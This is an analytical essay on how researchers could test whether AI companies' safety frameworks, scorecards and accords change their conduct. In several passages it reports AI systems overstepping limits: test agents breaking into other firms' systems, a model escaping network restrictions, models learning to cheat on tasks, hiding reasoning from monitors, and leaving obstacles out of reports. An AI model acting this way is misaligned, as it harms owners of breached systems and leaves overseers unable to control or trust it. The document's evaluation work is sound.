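The best evidence for this comes from the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, the index team asked developers for reports instead of relying on public information, and 14 submitted them. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company from the first edition disclosed something new. Much of this information would probably have stayed private if nobody had asked. Wan and colleagues say that some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Similarly, *AI Company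 Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition.

The pressure seems to work mainly on companies that fear a low rank. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 transparency index all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. That fear does not always keep scores up, since Meta's halved between 2024 and 2025. According to NDTV, Mistral did not answer the institute's survey despite repeated requests.

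There is less evidence that scorecards change anything beyond disclosure. Several of the new disclosures in 2024 only clarified that a company did not use human labour to create its training data, which informed readers but did not require the company to change its practices. The Toxics Release Inventory put pressure on companies to pollute less because reporting was compulsory, whereas an AI company can often improve its score by publishing another document.

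If scorecards change conduct, later scores become harder to interpret. Suppose a company signs a commitment, scores 40 per cent, and raises its score to 60 per cent after bad publicity. The scorecard may have caused the improvement, and the commitment may have mattered only because it gave the graders their criteria. Without it, they might have used another list, as the transparency index does. To separate the two effects, researchers would need companies that signed but were not scored, but the best-known AI companies are in almost every scorecard.

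## Testing whether AI safety frameworks change what companies do

There are too few AI companies for the many influences on their decisions to average out. Researchers therefore have to test a frontier safety framework by examining individual decisions and asking, for example, whether a company would have delayed a release or stopped a training run without the framework.

### Why the standard designs struggle

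The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered nine companies, two of which had not signed the Seoul commitments. Even if those two had come last, chance alone would produce that result one time in 36, or just under 3 per cent, because there are 36 ways to pick two companies out of nine. If only one company had not signed, the figure would be one in nine, or 11 per cent, so no result could reach the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Both figures also depend on companies having signed at random, which they did not.

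Leading AI companies also react to the same events. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began to review its own test records two days later, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office, and found that its models had also gained access to real systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their work that summer. Because one company's disclosure changed the other's behaviour, a difference-in-differences study would lack an unaffected comparison group.

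The frameworks also link companies' decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's conduct therefore depends partly on what other developers have adopted, so it has no single counterfactual.

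Self-reported outcomes can get worse when actual outcomes improve. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Suppose a company has ten such incidents a year and detects 20 per cent of them. It then adopts a framework and improves its monitoring, and the next year it has five incidents and detects 80 per cent of them. Its reports would double from two to four even though it had half as many incidents.

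Bayes' rule gives the weight of the evidence from a single episode:

odds after = odds before × P(action if the framework matters) ÷ P(action if it does not)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's safety framework is effective, then sees the company pause after a serious break-in. If the pause was 95 per cent likely with an effective framework and 85 per cent likely without one, the researcher's confidence rises only to 53 per cent. If the company instead does something that was 60 per cent likely with an effective framework and 10 per cent likely without one, confidence rises to 86 per cent. The most dramatic actions are often the least informative, because almost any company would have taken them even without an effective framework.

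### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Promises that apply at a stated threshold are the easiest to test, because the company has named the trigger and the response in advance. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

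Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The framework's first version, from December 2023, had already allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI first had to act on this promise more than two and a half years later, for a model called Astra.

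| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra |

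OpenAI acted at the threshold before it was sure that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's conclusion to the night before the announcement. The measures it lists include isolated testing environments, tighter network access and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slower release as required by the framework.

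It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise in full. It did not halt all development, since work that met the new controls continued. That is consistent with the 2025 framework if those controls amounted to a Critical standard, but the framework did not define one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A critic had complained in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that even the High standard was too vague to show how much assurance would be enough.

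The same vagueness affects the decision to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's test. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. There is no published threshold for how low the refusal rate could be, or how far monitoring could weaken, before OpenAI would have decided against release.

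OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the measures brought "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These burdens make it unlikely that the response was merely symbolic, but they do not show that the framework caused it.

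The Hugging Face break-in was an obvious alternative cause. In August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and Astra's possible rating. In September, it said that the two-week pause came after the break-in and was meant to harden the training systems. It gave no starting date in either account. If the pause began when OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it ended on 4 August, before anyone had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The pause is therefore poor evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did.

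A less dramatic measure is better evidence. After the break-in, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or evaluations. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. The break-in cannot easily explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than Sol, because Astra had no part in it.

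A similar contrast appeared in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. On the same day, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated High, to all customers in its access programme for advanced security work. The ratings may not explain the difference, because companies often release new products in stages, and OpenAI said the other approved customers would get GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

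These comparisons within one company hold its managers, investors and recent history constant, but not the danger of the models. A prudent company with no framework would also monitor a model more closely if it was better at hacking. But prudence alone should lead a company to tighten safeguards gradually as models improve, whereas a threshold should lead to a sudden jump. Researchers would need several models on each side of the threshold to detect that jump, and OpenAI decides which side each model is on.

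Government attention is another possible reason for a limited release. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an order on frontier AI, described as a voluntary collaboration with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies test Astra. The framework probably affected specific measures OpenAI took for Astra, such as the wider monitoring, but OpenAI would probably have taken some special precautions with such a model even without the framework.

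### Anthropic's filters against biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, also tied safeguards to models' capabilities. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company applied this promised safeguard to public use, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations until April 2026.

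A scorecard based on published documents would have given Anthropic full credit during those eleven months. The lapse may have been less dangerous than its size suggests, because a company knows who its contractors are. But it shows why researchers should measure the share of traffic a safeguard covers, not only whether the safeguard exists. The public learned of the lapse from Anthropic's own Risk Report of August 2026, which corrected the impression the company's earlier conduct had created.

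It is also uncertain whether the policy explains the filters. In June 2025 OpenAI described new safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. The two companies acted within weeks of each other. They might have been following their frameworks, or they might have noticed that their models had become more useful to someone planning an attack. The timing cannot separate these explanations because both companies had frameworks. A developer with equally capable models but no framework would have been a useful comparison.

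### Dropping the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. It also included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses.

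Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more open. An executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old text included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones.

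Critics saw a company abandoning a promise when it became inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. He says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The insider's point about the small print is fair, but it does not fully answer him. The insider concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and a commitment can mislead people who rely on it even if the company kept the right to withdraw it.

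The revision provides limited evidence about the pledge's effect. Anthropic could have kept a pledge that had no influence on its decisions without giving anything up. Removing it did some damage to the company's reputation, which suggests that people inside expected the pledge to constrain them eventually. The removal also shows how weak the constraint was, because the company could lift it before compliance required a major sacrifice. This is to be expected when a promise becomes hard to keep only later and nobody outside the company enforces it.

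Researchers could test whether the revision changed Anthropic's conduct by applying the old policy to each major decision since February. If they found a model that the new policy allowed but the old one would have stopped, then keeping the pledge would have changed what Anthropic did. If they found none, the revision would not yet have affected the company's conduct. Either way, they would need Anthropic's internal assessments of how close its models were to the old thresholds.

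In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, then halted some work in April and again in the summer. A simple before-and-after comparison might suggest, absurdly, that dropping the pledge made the company pause more.

### Which pauses did a framework require?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's statements give the reasons for the main stoppages of 2026. The table compares those reasons with what the companies' frameworks called for. Reinforcement learning, in the second column, is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

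| When | What stopped | Reason given | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement-learning tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were teaching models to cheat | Anthropic cites no clause |
| July–August, OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and, in one account, Astra | Only a review of safeguards |
| From 7 August, OpenAI | Work on Astra below the stricter controls | Astra's possible Critical rating | Yes, though the standard was unwritten |
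| Summer, Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests, and riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks | Its models' access to real systems | Anthropic cites no clause |
| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got past its network restrictions | Arguably, if that model was Critical |

OpenAI's framework has a clause for evidence that safeguards are failing, but it commits the company only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. So the framework did not require the first pause after the break-in. There is a stronger case that it required the September pause, because a model at the Critical level must have adequate safeguards during development, and an escape from network restrictions suggests that the safeguards were inadequate.

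The summer also offers the closest thing to a comparison between a company with a pledge to halt and one without. OpenAI's framework still contained a pledge, while Anthropic had dropped its own five months earlier. Both companies paused for weeks after their models broke into other people's systems. This suggests that an embarrassing incident is enough to make a leading developer pause, even without a written promise. The comparison covers only two companies, and Anthropic still had a policy of some kind, but the result is hard to explain if pledges were the main reason for the pauses.

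Anthropic's stoppage in April came before anyone had noticed the incidents, so public embarrassment cannot explain it. The company found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the stoppage it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in its production mix as faulty. In the same month it began a company-wide security effort that included moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic had good reasons of its own to do all this, which may coincide with the policy's aims but would exist without it. Faulty tasks produce worse models, and a thief who copied a model's weights would take the company's most valuable property.

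In late September OpenAI also held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both are safety problems, but customers would also complain about them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An outsider could not have used the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, whatever it was, to predict that GPT-6.2 would pass.

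Even the length of a pause can be uncertain. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that the September stoppage lasted 11 days, which would mean it ended in early October. But Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems. Some runs may have restarted earlier than others, though outsiders cannot tell without dated records.

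OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents delay as a policy, saying that a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory, and that Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. Neither company announced a general halt.

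### Signing a code when the law already applies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to offer a better comparison, because leading developers responded to it differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

But companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Suppose that companies would carry out 10 of 30 safety practices without any rules, that the Act raises this to 24 for everyone, and that signing the code adds 2 more. Signatories and non-signatories then differ by only 2 practices, although the Act and the code together added 16 for signatories. If the companies were otherwise alike, this difference is an estimate of what signing adds to the effect of the Act.

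Meta, which did not sign the code, scored higher in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index than either xAI or Mistral. Companies can also follow the code without signing it. Any developer can copy METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free sample framework that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter.

xAI's partial signature might allow a comparison within one company, between the subjects it signed up to and those it did not. It would have the same flaw as comparing food companies that pledge on salt with those that pledge on sugar. xAI declined the chapter on transparency and tied for the lowest score in the 2025 transparency index. The refusal may have left it free to be secretive, or it may have refused because it already was.

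American state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, also change what "voluntary" means. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes this, and a violation could cost it millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If the watchdog's reading of the law is right, a developer in California can choose much of what it promises but is legally required to keep those promises.

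If a law fines companies for breaking their safety commitments, a researcher can't attribute compliance to the voluntary promise alone, because a company may have complied to avoid the fine. A company that can be fined for breaking a precise commitment also has a reason to write a vague one, so compliance could rise while the frameworks become weaker.

Companies have begun to keep separate documents for these purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers systemic risk, the reporting of safety incidents and the procedure for changing the framework. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone who wants to attribute a decision to a voluntary policy will need to know which document the decision-makers used.

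### The White House accord and outside evaluators

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers of control, on 29 September 2026. Because leading developers again joined together, non-signatories will be a poor comparison group. Researchers can still record what each signatory was doing before it signed, which nobody did systematically for the 2023 White House commitments. Much of that record is already public for OpenAI.

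| What the accord asks for | What OpenAI already had |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of models in training and use | Monitoring of everything Astra did with tools, since August |
| An internal team to check the controls | A Safety Advisory Group that reviews safeguards |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Outside testing when the company thought it warranted and good testers were available |
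| An independent board committee | A board committee on safety and security |

The accord could therefore add most at the third layer, by making an optional practice regular. How much it adds will depend on terms the companies have yet to settle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

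Even regular outside evaluation might have happened without the accord. Anthropic had already said in August that it planned to have METR independently review its incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. If evaluators start work in 2027, these earlier pledges will be another possible explanation for any apparent effect of the accord.

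Outside evaluators could make it much easier to find out what a company did. The companies' own checks have missed serious problems, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not find misbehaviour as severe as the incidents revealed. But an evaluator who only tests models will not learn why managers acted as they did, because that requires reading the records of their decisions.

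### A feasible study

Researchers could start by archiving every framework and listing each promise with its trigger, the action it calls for and the person who decides. When a company revises a promise, the old version should stay on the list.

Before seeing any results, researchers should publish which outcomes they intend to measure. These should be outcomes that a company can't easily improve by writing another document, such as the number of days a release was delayed, the share of training work that stopped, and the share of traffic that passed through a promised filter. The study should also include decisions that a model had not reached a threshold, because otherwise a company could look perfectly compliant by never finding that a threshold had been crossed.

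The most useful records would be internal plans made before a decision. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. It moves the release to 15 March after a security incident, then to 25 March after rating the model above a threshold. The incident accounts for up to 14 days of delay and the rating for up to 10. OpenAI should have such records, because its framework commits it to document what the Safety Advisory Group receives, what the group decides and why.

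A ten-day delay after a rating could still reflect ordinary caution about a dangerous model. The records might show the reason for the delay, because each possible reason should leave different evidence.

| Possible reason for a delay | What the records should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| The framework | Plans change when reviewers record the rating, the new safeguards match the text, and staff had proposed less |
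| A recent incident | Plans change at the incident, including for models below the threshold |
| Product quality | Similar delays for defects that have nothing to do with thresholds |
| Law or government pressure | Plans change after advice from lawyers or requests from officials |

Before each major decision, evaluators inside a company could also write down what the framework's text requires and, separately, what they would expect from a company that cared only about its profits and reputation. Decisions where the two predictions match would provide little evidence of the framework's effect. If the company followed the text in nine of ten decisions where they differed, that would be strong evidence that the framework had influenced it. A result at least that favourable would occur only about 1 per cent of the time if each outcome were equally likely without the framework. The current debates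 over withholding models would be a good place to start, since their outcomes are still unknown.

Companies could run a small experiment on their reviewers, although they will not assign safeguards for dangerous models at random. Staff would read the same fictional case files and recommend whether to release each model, with a randomly chosen half also receiving the relevant part of the framework. A difference between the groups would show that the text can change a recommendation, but not that managers accept such recommendations when a competitor is about to release its own model.

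OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. If companies wrote such documents as they went along and kept every draft, researchers would not have to rely on the memories of managers, who may credit the framework with decisions that had other causes.

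The companies would still decide which researchers to let in. Those that expect their records to look good are the most likely to agree, so an agreement signed now to study future decisions would be more useful than an invitation to study past successes. The agreement should also let the researchers publish an unfavourable result and limit what the company can remove from the report.
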